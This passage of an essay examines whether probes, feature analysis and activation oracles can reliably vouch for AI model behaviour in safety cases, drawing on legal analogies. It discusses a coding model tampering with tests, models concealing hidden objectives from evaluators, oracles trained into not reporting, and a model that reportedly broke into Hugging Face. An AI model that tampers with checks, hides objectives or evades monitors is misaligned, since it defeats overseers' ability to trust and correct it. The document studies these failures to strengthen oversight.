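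Spam is easier to define than tampering, so these rates may not carry over. Still, most of the verdicts that rounding changed were for scores very close to the threshold, and 0.03 is probably not that close. The greater risk is that a reviewer reruns the original prompt and gets different text. The developer should therefore store the text the model originally produced, along with the batch size and number format, so that the reviewer can score that text.

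### Present but not used

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activity, but the model may not use it. In Ferrara's masked introspection study, for instance, a probe detected internal alterations that the model did not report.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied this gap in six Pythia models, with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of training. For each model and stage, Xun took three measurements on four types of task:

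1. How well a probe could read the relevant variable from the model's activity.
2. How well the model's own answer scores reflected the correct answer.
3. Whether pushing the activity along the probe's direction, meaning the pattern given by its weights, changed the answer more than an equally large push in a random direction.

The probes were almost perfect after 1,000 training steps, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. The largest model's own answers were close to guessing at that point (0.524) and reached 0.909 only at the end of training. Pushing along the probe's direction had no more effect than random pushes in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. It made the answers worse in four and better in one, the largest model after 8,000 steps. It did not help that model at the stages measured just before and after.

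The models may still have used the information through a different pattern or in another place, because Xun tried only the simplest possible push, at a single layer. A repeat on OLMo 2 models gave weaker results in the same direction. The results do show that an excellent probe can have weights that reveal little about what drives the model's behaviour.

Whether a probe must read a pattern that affects the model's behaviour depends on the developer's claim. A probe can detect tampering by reading something that merely accompanies it, and the developer then mainly needs error rates. If the developer claims that the model *intended* to cheat, or that suppressing a pattern will stop it from cheating, the pattern has to affect behaviour. A probe that reads something incidental is also more likely to fail when circumstances change.

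### Features and circuits

A probe tests for something its designer chose in advance. Researchers who don't know what to look for often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activity from a few items in a large dictionary. They call these items features and name each one by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. A circuit is a set of features or other components, and the connections between them, that together carry out a task. In one well-known circuit, one part marks each word in the text with the word that came before it, and another uses those marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.

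A developer could use this kind of analysis to argue that the coding model passed its test honestly, because a feature for locating bugs was active and a feature for editing expected values was not. But both feature labels are guesses. The second feature might respond to the punctuation of test files, so it would be active whenever the model read one, whether or not the model cheated.

Researchers can test such a guess by removing the feature from a run in which the model cheated and seeing whether the cheating stops, or by adding it to an honest run and seeing whether cheating starts. They also need to compare the effect with that of removing something arbitrary. In the study of security flaws by Li, Ma and colleagues, removing random patterns also changed some of the model's verdicts. If removing the feature changes nothing, it may still have contributed to the cheating, because the model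 may have a second route to the same behaviour.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the field and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They describe a gap between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it, including reasoning "that we cannot yet trace". They list problems with sparse autoencoders, including features that split or absorb one another, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. They warn that partial understanding can create false confidence. They also consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough to detect failures that behavioural tests miss, such as a model that behaves well only because it expects a test.

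An incomplete analysis can still support an accusation that a model cheated. If removing a feature reliably stops the model from editing tests, that is informative even when most of the model is not understood. It is harder to show that the model did not cheat. A developer who infers this from the absence of active cheating features would have to show that the dictionary contains every feature the model could cheat with. On the evidence in the survey, nobody can show that for a leading model today.

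### Asking another model what the activity means

An activation oracle answers questions about a model's activity in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build one by giving a copy of the model extra training. To use it:

1. They run the model under examination on some text and copy its activity at one layer.
2. They write a prompt for the oracle that contains a question and a row of placeholder symbols.
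3. They add the copied activity to the oracle's own activity at the placeholders, scaled to a similar strength.
4. The oracle writes an answer.

The oracle trains on about a million examples. Some are questions about a model's hidden instructions, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the point where the activity came from.

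Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that examines a model's internals. Across four such audits, oracles equalled or beat the earlier tools of this kind. They were also often wrong. Nobody had trained them to express uncertainty, so they usually gave an answer even when they had little evidence.

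A confabulation is a plausible statement with no basis in the activity it supposedly describes. Jakkli and colleagues gave a Qwen model arithmetic problems and asked its oracle to predict each answer before the model wrote anything. The oracle repeatedly predicted 10 and 12, even when the right answer was 138 or −8369. In another test, while the model was working out how many ice cubes remained in a frying pan, the oracle badly misidentified the subject of the problem. Its other answers were often too vague to be wrong. In one test, a judge model classed 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic.

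An oracle can also be right because it recovers nearby words from the activity and answers from them, as anyone with the transcript could. Researchers call this text inversion, and it is a risk because much of the oracle's training consists of predicting nearby words. Jakkli and colleagues controlled for it with pairs of problems, one complete and one with a fact missing. For example, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its area. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur in the model's work on either version. The words were identical but the model had read different problems, so its activity should have differed. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and never identified what was missing.

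The oracle did better at detecting interference. When the researchers pushed the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it showed in the text.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think some of the earlier failures came from the scoring. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a sycophancy test, this left the original oracle with 50% accuracy, but the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also calculated an AUROC for sycophancy, on just 20 prompts, and got 0.60. Bauer and colleagues also trained a better oracle, mostly with questions about how a model's reasoning would continue. Its score for avoiding hallucination rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

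Oracles trained on single narrow tasks matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. In the observer study, an oracle also did worse than a model trained to report on itself. An oracle's advantage is that people can ask it new questions, but nobody has measured its error rate on those questions.

### Better reconstruction, more invention

A newer tool tries to do without labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One describes an LLM's activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description. Descriptions that allow better reconstructions earn more reward. This resembles checking a translation by having someone else translate it back.

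The check is weaker than it looks. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to split the descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the text that had produced the activity. For the four tools that Anthropic released, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. In one example, from a Qwen model, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave three other names.

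The same descriptions were also quite informative. A reader model that saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A claim the text doesn't support could still accurately describe something the model had inferred. But when Lek and colleagues retrained the tools on three open models, confabulation and writing defects increased as the reconstructions improved. Training rewards whatever helps the second model rebuild the activity, and a wrong name can help by indicating that the passage concerns a name. Lek and colleagues' method slows the growth in confabulation but doesn't stop it.

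The tool's stated confidence is a poor guide to which claims to believe. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal in any of the four they tested. Asking the same question repeatedly and checking whether the answers agreed worked better. Bauer and colleagues tried this on secret words. A single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Among cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but fewer than one case in five met that threshold. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp got the best results when they listed the possible answers beforehand and had the oracle score each one. A reviewer can list the possible answers to "Did the model edit the test file?" but not to "What is the model planning?"

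### A second speaker

An oracle is a language model with its own knowledge, so its answer may come from that knowledge and not from the activity it is describing. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier tools of this kind with facts about invented people, such as their favourite food. Both tools scored zero when only the model under examination had learned the facts, but they gave the correct answer between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the tool and the question, when only the describing model had learned them. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers. But the model under examination knew none of these facts, so a faithful description of its activity could not have contained them.

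Activation oracles are somewhat better. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles recovered similar facts that only the examined model had learned, though in just 14% of cases for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

Jakkli and colleagues met the same problem with politically censored topics. They tested whether an oracle could reveal facts that a Chinese model had learned but would not discuss, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. On some of these topics, the oracle revealed more when they gave it none of that model's activity. It had learned the facts in its original training, and the extra training had apparently made it less likely to withhold them.

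An oracle can also learn not to report what it detects. Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on activity from the models with secret words, expecting each to specialize in its own model's word. Under the training method where the effect was clearest, an ordinary oracle recovered the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret. The word was still detectable inside the failing oracle, and disabling some of what its later layers had learned restored the answer. They write in their blog post, *When activation oracles learn not to read*, that the failing oracle was usually confident. So an overseer who retrains an oracle on a suspect model could cause it to fail to report what the overseer is looking for.

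The wording of the question also matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeated the question with the options swapped to offset any preference for the last option.

### When an interpreter is only a conduit

Courts face a similar problem when a witness reports what someone said through an interpreter. In 2019 a US Border Patrol agent, Brian Mauler, found Ulises Romeo Lucas-Hernandez near the Mexican border and questioned him in Spanish. Mauler later testified, in English, that Lucas-Hernandez had admitted entering the country illegally. Mauler had taken a two-month Spanish course and acknowledged he was not fluent enough to hold a conversation.

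Bolton (2024), in *USA v. Lucas-Hernandez*, wrote for a federal appeal court that the trial judge should have considered whether the translation could fairly count as the defendant's own statement. A court asks four things:

1. Which side supplied the interpreter?
2. Did the interpreter have any motive to mislead or distort?
3. How qualified and how skilled in the language was the interpreter?
4. Did people afterwards act consistently with the translation?

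If the answers are satisfactory, the court treats the interpreter as a mere "language conduit" and the words as the original speaker's. The conviction stood because the other evidence was strong enough without the admission.

Another federal appeal court takes a stricter view when the defendant's right to confront witnesses is at stake. Manoucheka Charles, who spoke Creole, answered an airport officer's questions through a telephone interpreter. The officer testified that Charles said she had noticed her travel document was illegal because it "didn't fit her profile". In *United States v. Charles*, Barkett (2013) held that there were two speakers, Charles in Creole and the interpreter in English, and that Charles had a right to question the interpreter. Otherwise her lawyer could not find out which Creole word the interpreter had translated as "illegal". Other courts still use the conduit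 approach, as the District Court of the Virgin Islands noted in *United States v. Saldana-Sanchez* (2023).

Today's oracles would probably fail the test for a conduit on open-ended questions, although no court has considered this. The developer usually supplies both the oracle and the model. The oracle has no stake in the outcome, but it was trained to answer even when it could not read the activity, and that distorts its answers just as a motive would. Its qualifications also depend on the question. Mauler had asked several hundred people the same three questions, mostly in Spanish, which is some reason to trust him with those three. Similarly, an oracle's skill at picking a secret word from a list does not show that it can describe a plan.

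The fourth factor is the most useful for a reviewer. If an oracle reports that the model intends to edit the test, she can see whether the model goes on to edit it. She has fewer other ways to check a translation than a court does, because a second Creole speaker could have listened to a recording of Charles, but nobody can read a model's activity directly and correct the oracle.

### What a breath test comes with

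A breath-alcohol machine is a better comparison for a probe than an interpreter is. A prosecutor doesn't have to call a scientist at every drink-driving trial to explain how the machine works, because a court has already examined that question for the whole type of machine. In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (Hoens, 2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered the scientific reliability of one such machine, the Alcotest. The court accepted readings from machines calibrated under a set protocol and required recalibration twice a year.

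Each test then needs its own checks. New Jersey Courts list them in a summary of a 2015 case, *State v. Kuropchak*. The operator watches the suspect for twenty minutes. The machine tests the air in the room for chemicals that could interfere. It also measures a solution of known strength, and the result must fall between 0.095 and 0.105. At trial, the prosecution must produce the latest calibration report, the latest report on a change of solution, and a certificate for the solution used in that defendant's test.

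The paperwork is specific to the machine. One *New Standard Solution Report* (2026) from Cherry Hill Township gives the serial number of a police station's Alcotest, the date of its last calibration, and the lot number of its new solution. It also lists three control tests, separated by air blanks, with readings from two sensors for each test. According to New Jersey Courts in a later case, the readings in *Kuropchak* were inadmissible because the prosecution offered the wrong certificate.

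Marc Dennis, a state police coordinator who calibrated the machines, allegedly did so improperly, which cast doubt on readings from otherwise approved machines. In 2024 the New Jersey Supreme Court was still deciding what to do about the affected convictions. It had a 180-page spreadsheet of every calibration and solution change in the state from November 2008 to June 2016. Without such records, nobody could have told which readings were suspect. Seton Hall Law's *Untestable Drunk Driving Test* also criticises the original approval, because the manufacturer would not sell the device for independent testing and its contract barred the state from reverse engineering it.

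### Five showings for a readout

No law or safety standard sets out what a developer must show before relying on a readout. The following list is an inference from the experiments above and from how courts treat interpreters and breath tests.

1. **Validation on this model version.** A probe's weights fit the activity of the model that supplied its training examples. The developer should test the tool on the model in the safety case, with planted examples of the behaviour and with tasks and methods that the tool has not seen.
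2. **A known error rate.** For a probe, this means the miss rate and false alarm rate at the threshold the developer will use. For an oracle, it means the share of its claims that are wrong, on questions of the same kind, and how often it gives no usable answer.
3. **A causal check.** The developer should alter what the tool detects and see whether the behaviour changes, with random alterations for comparison. This is essential for a claim about what caused the model's behaviour. For a detector with good error rates it is less important, but a failed check is a warning that the detector may not work in new conditions.
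4. **Comparison with a simpler method.** The developer should find out how well somebody could do with the transcript alone, and, for an oracle, how well a linear probe does. An oracle also needs the equivalent of the air blank, which is to ask it the same question without any activity. The workshop version of Jakkli and colleagues' work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends making this a standard check.
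5. **Revalidation after retraining.** This applies when the developer retrains either the model or the tool, since Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles got worse through training that should have helped them.

It is easy to neglect comparing a readout with simpler methods, and some readouts would do no better than those methods. When Li and colleagues repeated a standard test of one description tool on a Llama model, the tool answered 64% of questions correctly, the same share the model got right without the tool by reading only the original text.

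A developer could copy the per-test checks too. With each batch of real runs, it could score a few stored runs in which the model is known to have tampered and a few known to be clean. If the scores for these known runs fell outside their expected ranges, it could discard the whole batch's scores. The developer could log the results of these checks with the model and probe versions and the layer and position the activity came from. If someone later found a fault in the probe, the developer could use the log to trace every safety case that had relied on it.

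These controls have a weakness that the Alcotest's do not. The developer has to plant the tampering, and tampering that a model starts on its own may look different inside the model. The Alcotest is checked with an alcohol solution whose strength a laboratory can certify, and the alcohol in it is the same substance as the alcohol on a driver's breath.

In the tampering case, the developer has offered only the score of 0.03. It would also need to show how often its probe gives scores that low to runs of this model in which tampering did occur. For a simple edit, comparing the test file before and after the run will probably give better evidence than the probe, as it does than the chain of thought. The probe is more likely to be worth using when the files don't settle the matter, for instance when the model has changed a test with permission and the question is whether it knew the new version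 was wrong.

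## Who can vouch for a model's output, and how can others test it?

Suppose the developer in the tampering case has validated its probe, and an engineer is ready to certify the score of 0.03. She can state which model the developer ran, which probe scored the run and how the software stored the result. If the probe gave scores that low to 6 of 100 test runs in which the model had tampered, she can state that too. She can't certify from the score that this run was clean, because the probe might have missed tampering here as it did in those six runs.

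The officer who operates an Alcotest can describe the twenty-minute wait and the control readings but can't independently confirm how much alcohol was in the driver's breath. Any sponsor of machine output faces the same limit, and many know less than the officer does. Roth warns that human experts in court often just repeat what a machine has printed, which gives the false impression that someone has examined the machine.

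### Five candidates

The table compares five possible sponsors. The ratings are inferences from the legal rules and the experiments described so far.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Openness to questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who ran the test | Knows the prompts, settings and discarded attempts, but perhaps not how the probe works | Works for the developer | Good, if the developer allows it |
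| Developer as a company | Holds nearly all the records, spread across many staff | Gains most from approval | Answers through people it selects |
| Outside evaluator | Knows what its access agreement lets it see | Better, though the developer may have selected it | Good, except on confidential matters |
| Second AI model | Knows whatever text or activity it receives | May share the first model's training and blind spots | Unlimited, but its answers need their own error rate |
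| The model itself | May have some access to its own internal states | None | Unlimited, with the same problem |

The engineer comes closest to a courtroom sponsor, though the transcript and the probe score may need different engineers to vouch for them. Questioning the engineers does little good if the reviewer lacks the records to base questions on, as Seema Misra's defence did.

No engineer knows everything their company knows, but US civil procedure provides a way to question the company itself. The opposing party lists the topics, and the company must then choose people to testify and prepare them with whatever it knows or could reasonably find out. A reviewer could ask a model's developer to do the same, so that its representatives can answer questions about work they weren't involved in.

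A second AI model can read more transcripts than any person could. But the jury of models in Li, Ma and colleagues' study failed to spot most of the incorrect security analyses. A second model's verdict is also a machine output, so it needs its own foundation. Someone who has measured how often the second model is right could sponsor its verdicts.

The model can't supply that foundation itself, because its assurance that its self-reports are accurate would be another self-report. There is still good reason to question it, because it may have information about its own processing that outsiders lack, as the experiment with the observer role suggested.

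### What a developer signs

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. This makes certain people answerable for a release, but an executive, unlike the signer of a Rule 902(13) certificate, could approve the release without knowing how a probe works.

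Developers can also know less about their own systems than they think. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no monitoring was running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. An OpenAI manager could have sincerely certified the company's monitoring a week earlier and been wrong.

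OpenAI's new monitoring uses classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every token. They are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying, and they add roughly 20% to the compute needed. OpenAI now requires them for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company already relies on these readouts to protect its training runs, so a reviewer could reasonably ask who vouches for their error rates.

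In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November it had introduced safety cases and reviews between stages, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Each review would be a convenient point to require a named signer for every important piece of evidence, an idea that comes from the courtroom rules rather than from OpenAI.

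### What outside evaluators may see

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four outside organisations that signed up in November 2026 to assess the company from within: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangement includes protocols on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one outside assessment. The nonprofit research lab will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Its staff can read raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and safety case documentation. They can also run some of their own tests on a few models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

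OpenAI keeps a good deal of control. It approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. In return, Transluce can report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. The board's Safety and Security Committee will get an unredacted copy, so it can question Transluce about findings that outside reviewers may never learn of.

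Apollo Research tests models for covert attempts to subvert their developers. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it has negotiated for six of its staff to work inside OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will examine whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable, which bears directly on whether anyone can rely on a chain of thought that shows no sign of it. Apollo can also publicly explain the limits of its work.

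Evaluators who see only the finished model can't vouch for much of what happened before it was finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in happened well before a final version existed, so tests on the final version could not have caught it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A six-week visit can support a statement about the models and tests that existed during that time.

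In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but considers the pilot a retreat from the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI intend to produce a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### Developers' reasons for refusing

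*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a Catch-22 that people tend to face when they want to challenge a proprietary system. They must justify their request for access, but they need that access to get the information that would justify it.

One study examined 24 proceedings in which a party sought the source code of TrueAllele, the DNA program from the Hillary case. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. In one refusal, *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court reasoned that the defence could assess the program from published descriptions of its method and existing validation studies.

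A New Jersey court disagreed in *State v. Pickett* (2021), noting that the program's own developer, Mark Perlin, had co-written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies. The defence also had unusually strong support for its request because a court in an earlier case had ordered disclosure of the code for FST, another DNA program that used a similar method. An audit of that code found that FST left out some weakly informative parts of the DNA, which nobody could have learned from its documentation. The omission was later shown to make the program overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

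An AI developer's description of a probe could leave out a similar detail. For example, the software might skip runs above a certain length, which might be the ones where the model had the most opportunity to cheat.

Developers also argue that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, expose users' private data or cost too much. Some of these reasons are good, since transcripts may contain users' medical questions and stolen model weights can't be recalled. Outside testing has risks too. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests at two external testers.

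But a good reason to withhold one kind of access may not be a reason to withhold others. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often substitute for another. A challenger who can't see a model's internals might learn as much from user logs and the right to query the model, given enough computing power. They also list expertise and infrastructure among the things challengers lack, so access may be of little use to a reviewer without them.

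Google and AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI auditing, ran an evaluation in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment meant to let two parties combine a model and a test without handing either over. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the enclave ran only after both sides had approved the job and agreed on who would receive the result. The security measures added less than 5% to the computing needed.

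The seal still depended partly on Google. AVERI still could not inspect some proprietary code, and Google's services both signed and verified the report attesting to what had run inside the enclave. A sceptic would have to trust the company whose claim was being tested, as with a hash that only the developer holds.

### What outside tests can miss

Even a completely independent evaluator may not be able to vouch for some claims. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests can't establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective throughout testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. This is Janssen's criterion applied to a model's character instead of a single event.

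Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence isn't of a kind that could support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They examined laws and guidelines from around the world and found that these increasingly presume evidence that outside verifiers can't obtain. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on demographic bias.

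They propose adding evidence from inside the model to the access evaluators already get. They cite linear probes that caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. Using such probes requires the model's weights, its internal activity and held-out test data, which outside verifiers don't usually have. They also concede that interpretability isn't mature enough to close the gap by itself.

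Their argument rules out proof from behaviour alone, but behavioural tests can still provide evidence. If models with a hidden objective would reveal it in one test out of ten, a long series of varied tests with no sign of it should lower a reviewer's suspicion. The tests fail only to the extent that the model can recognise them and adjust its behaviour. An evaluator could therefore vouch for how often the tests detect hidden objectives that researchers have planted in models, but not that the model under review has none.

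### Tests in place of cross-examination

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Roth's safeguards for machine evidence suggest how a reviewer could do this with a model's output. She wrote them for courts, so the tests below adapt them.

Some safeguards apply before a system produces any output. Breath-test protocols specify in advance how the operator must proceed. Roth also favors "adversarial design", in which people with competing interests help build the system. For the tampering probe, the developer and reviewer could agree on the threshold, the wording of the questions and the runs to include before anyone sees a score. The reviewer could also write some of the planted cases herself and keep them secret until the developer has finished adjusting the probe. The developer then couldn't tune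 the probe, even unintentionally, to those cases before they are used to measure its error rate.

Roth also wants the opposing party to have access to the machine before trial so that it can try different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert. A reviewer can do this with a stored transcript. She makes two copies, one of which includes an edit to the test file, and asks the model about each in both a neutral and an accusing tone:

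| | Neutral question | Accusing question |
|---|---|---|
| **Transcript with the edit** | The model should admit the edit | The model should admit the edit |
| **Transcript without the edit** | The model should deny an edit | The model should deny an edit |

Answers that vary by row depend on what happened in the transcript, while answers that vary by column depend on how the reviewer asked. She would need to repeat each combination many times, then check some cases in which the model made the edit itself, because the results for inserted edits may not carry over.

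Roth would require disclosure of source code where it is needed to examine a machine's claims properly. A language model's code reveals little about why the model gives a particular answer, since most of what matters is in the learned weights. A description of what training rewarded would usually be more useful. The developer also has to keep the version in question available. Cen and colleagues note that companies update and retire models, which can make it impossible to examine the one that caused a dispute.

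Another safeguard is to disclose earlier outputs. In federal criminal cases, prosecutors must hand over certain earlier statements by their witnesses, and Roth would extend the idea to machines. Her example is the stored data from a breath-test machine's other tests, which may reveal a fault that a single printout would not. A reviewer should likewise get every answer the model gave to a self-report question, including those the developer discarded, and a probe's scores on other runs of the same model. A score of 0.03 would mean little if the probe had scored every run that week between 0.02 and 0.04.

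### When a model contradicts itself

In a draft note to Rule 707, Furman suggests that an opponent might discredit AI output by showing earlier inconsistencies or a specific contradiction, as lawyers can do with a witness who once gave a different account. He compares this to Rule 806, which lets a party attack the credibility of an absent person whose hearsay statement is in evidence.

The earlier story is harder to use as proof of what happened, because it is an out-of-court statement. Rule 801(d)(1)(A) has traditionally allowed this use only if the witness gave the earlier statement under oath, such as at a deposition. A proposed amendment would drop the oath requirement. It was due to take effect on 1 December 2026 if the Supreme Court adopted it and Congress did not block it. Both versions require the witness to testify at the trial and be subject to cross-examination about the earlier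 statement, so neither would cover a model's earlier answers.

A reviewer has no such rule to satisfy, but she has to interpret inconsistency differently in a model than in a person. When a person gives two incompatible accounts of the same morning, at least one is false, and the person may have a reason for changing the story. A single odd answer from a model may just come from random sampling, so a change in how often the model gives an answer is more informative.

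Suppose the reviewer tells the model that a complete command log exists and asks whether it tampered with the file. Over 100 trials, it denies tampering 60 times. In another 100 trials, she tells it that the log has been lost, and it denies tampering 95 times. What happened to the file is the same in both sets, so the difference must come from what she told the model. That would be a strong reason not to rely on the denials, though it wouldn't prove tampering.

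A contradiction between the model's answer and an independent record is better still. If the model denies opening the test file and the command log shows that it did, the reviewer knows to doubt the denial. If she instead found a conflict between the denial and the chain of thought or the probe score, she would learn only that at least one of the two was wrong.

Consistent answers prove less than inconsistent ones, because a model that has learned to deny misconduct may deny it in all 100 answers out of a single habit. Likewise, a probe will make the same mistake every time it gets the same activity.

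### Who has to go first?

Under draft Rule 901(c), on deepfakes, the proponent has to prove that an item is probably authentic only after the challenger has produced evidence of fabrication. The draft also covers self-authenticating items and requires notice before trial.

Furman explains that a party shouldn't be able to put the court and the other side to the expense of an inquiry just by saying "deepfake". Courts already resist such challenges. One court excluded a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message because the defence hadn't tried to connect it to the messages in evidence.

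Once the challenger has made the first showing, the proponent will ordinarily need more than testimony from a witness with knowledge, because a person who knows the speaker or the scene may sincerely believe that a deepfake is genuine. The committee doesn't think it needs the rule yet, because only fifteen federal judges in a survey reported having dealt with a deepfake issue. It plans to keep a draft ready in case that changes.

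The order makes sense for a video, which the challenger can usually watch, have an expert analyse and compare with other footage. A reviewer of a safety case may have only the score or the quoted answer, while the developer has the model, the logs and the test results. A reviewer who had to show grounds for suspicion before seeing them would face the Catch-22 that Cen and colleagues describe. The English presumption about computers put the sub-postmasters in a similar position.

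Requiring the developer to go first also has a drawback. A reviewer could demand endless tests without giving a reason, and a competitor or campaigner in the same position might do so to cause delay. The draft rule's first step protects proponents from this.

One solution is to let the type of dispute determine who goes first. The developer should go first on reliability, because it can measure error rates and is asking others to rely on them. If it refuses, the reviewer should treat the evidence as unproven, but not as false. If the developer is accused of forging a transcript, the draft rule's order is more reasonable, provided the developer gave someone else a hash when the run ended. Without the hash, the reviewer would be unlikely to find grounds for suspicion.

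It could also help to let the reviewer pick a fixed number of runs at random and see everything about them, without having to justify the choice. If the developer had wrongly recorded 5% of a large set of runs, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The developer would know in advance the most work the check could require, and any error in the sample would give the reviewer grounds to ask for more. No court or safety standard prescribes this arrangement, but it would let a reviewer do what the *Pickett* defence could do only because of a court order in another case.

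## How much weight should each kind of evidence carry in a safety case?

Courts keep some evidence from jurors for fear that they will give it too much weight. A reviewer of a safety case is an expert, so she may not need that protection. She could look at the model's denial, its chain of thought and the probe score, and give weak evidence little weight.

### Weighing instead of excluding

Many lawyers have taken this view of trials where a judge alone decides the facts. *Binding Hercules* (Wittlin, 2023) quotes the evidence scholar Charles McCormick, who called the rules "absurdly inappropriate" where there is no jury. American judges in such trials sometimes admit doubtful evidence "for what it is worth". European courts generally have fewer rules of admission, and their judges decide how much each item proves and explain why.

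US government agencies have similar freedom, and their officials resemble a safety reviewer more than jurors do. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a doctor's written report could support a finding that a truck driver claiming disability benefits was not disabled. It held this even though the report was hearsay, nobody had cross-examined the doctor, and the driver and his own doctor had testified that he was disabled.

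*Administrative Law* (Faines, 1982) reports that an equally divided Supreme Court of Pennsylvania took a middle course in 1981, allowing hearsay alone to support an agency's finding if the proponent laid some foundation for its reliability or if its reliability was obvious on its face.

Experts who are relied on to discount evidence may not manage it. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), ran experiments in which judges learned things they were not supposed to consider, such as a party's demands in settlement talks. The information often influenced their decisions, even when they themselves had ruled it inadmissible. In some cases judges did ignore it, such as when they disregarded what a search had found in deciding whether there had been good enough grounds for the search. Wittlin points out that the judges did not have to write reasoned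 decisions, which might have helped them ignore the information.

A reviewer could likewise decide that a denial is worthless and still find it reassuring, which is close to Šekrst's reason for excluding trained denials. Wittlin proposes having a second judge screen the most harmful evidence, so that the judge who decides the case never sees it. A body that reviews safety cases could have one team check the evidence's foundations and another weigh what passes, though this is an inference from her proposal.

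Weak evidence can also harm someone who reasons perfectly. *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012) gives the example of a juror who must decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour. The juror considers every speed from 0 to 100 equally likely, and he loses 100 points for a wrong verdict. One piece of evidence takes 5 points of effort to understand and reveals whether the speed was below 20. Another takes 35 points and reveals whether the speed was between 10 and 50.

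| What the juror examines | Effort | Chance of a wrong verdict | Total expected cost to the juror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 50 |
| The easy evidence | 5 | 30% | 35 |
| The hard evidence | 35 | 10% | 45 |
| Both | 40 | 0% | 40 |

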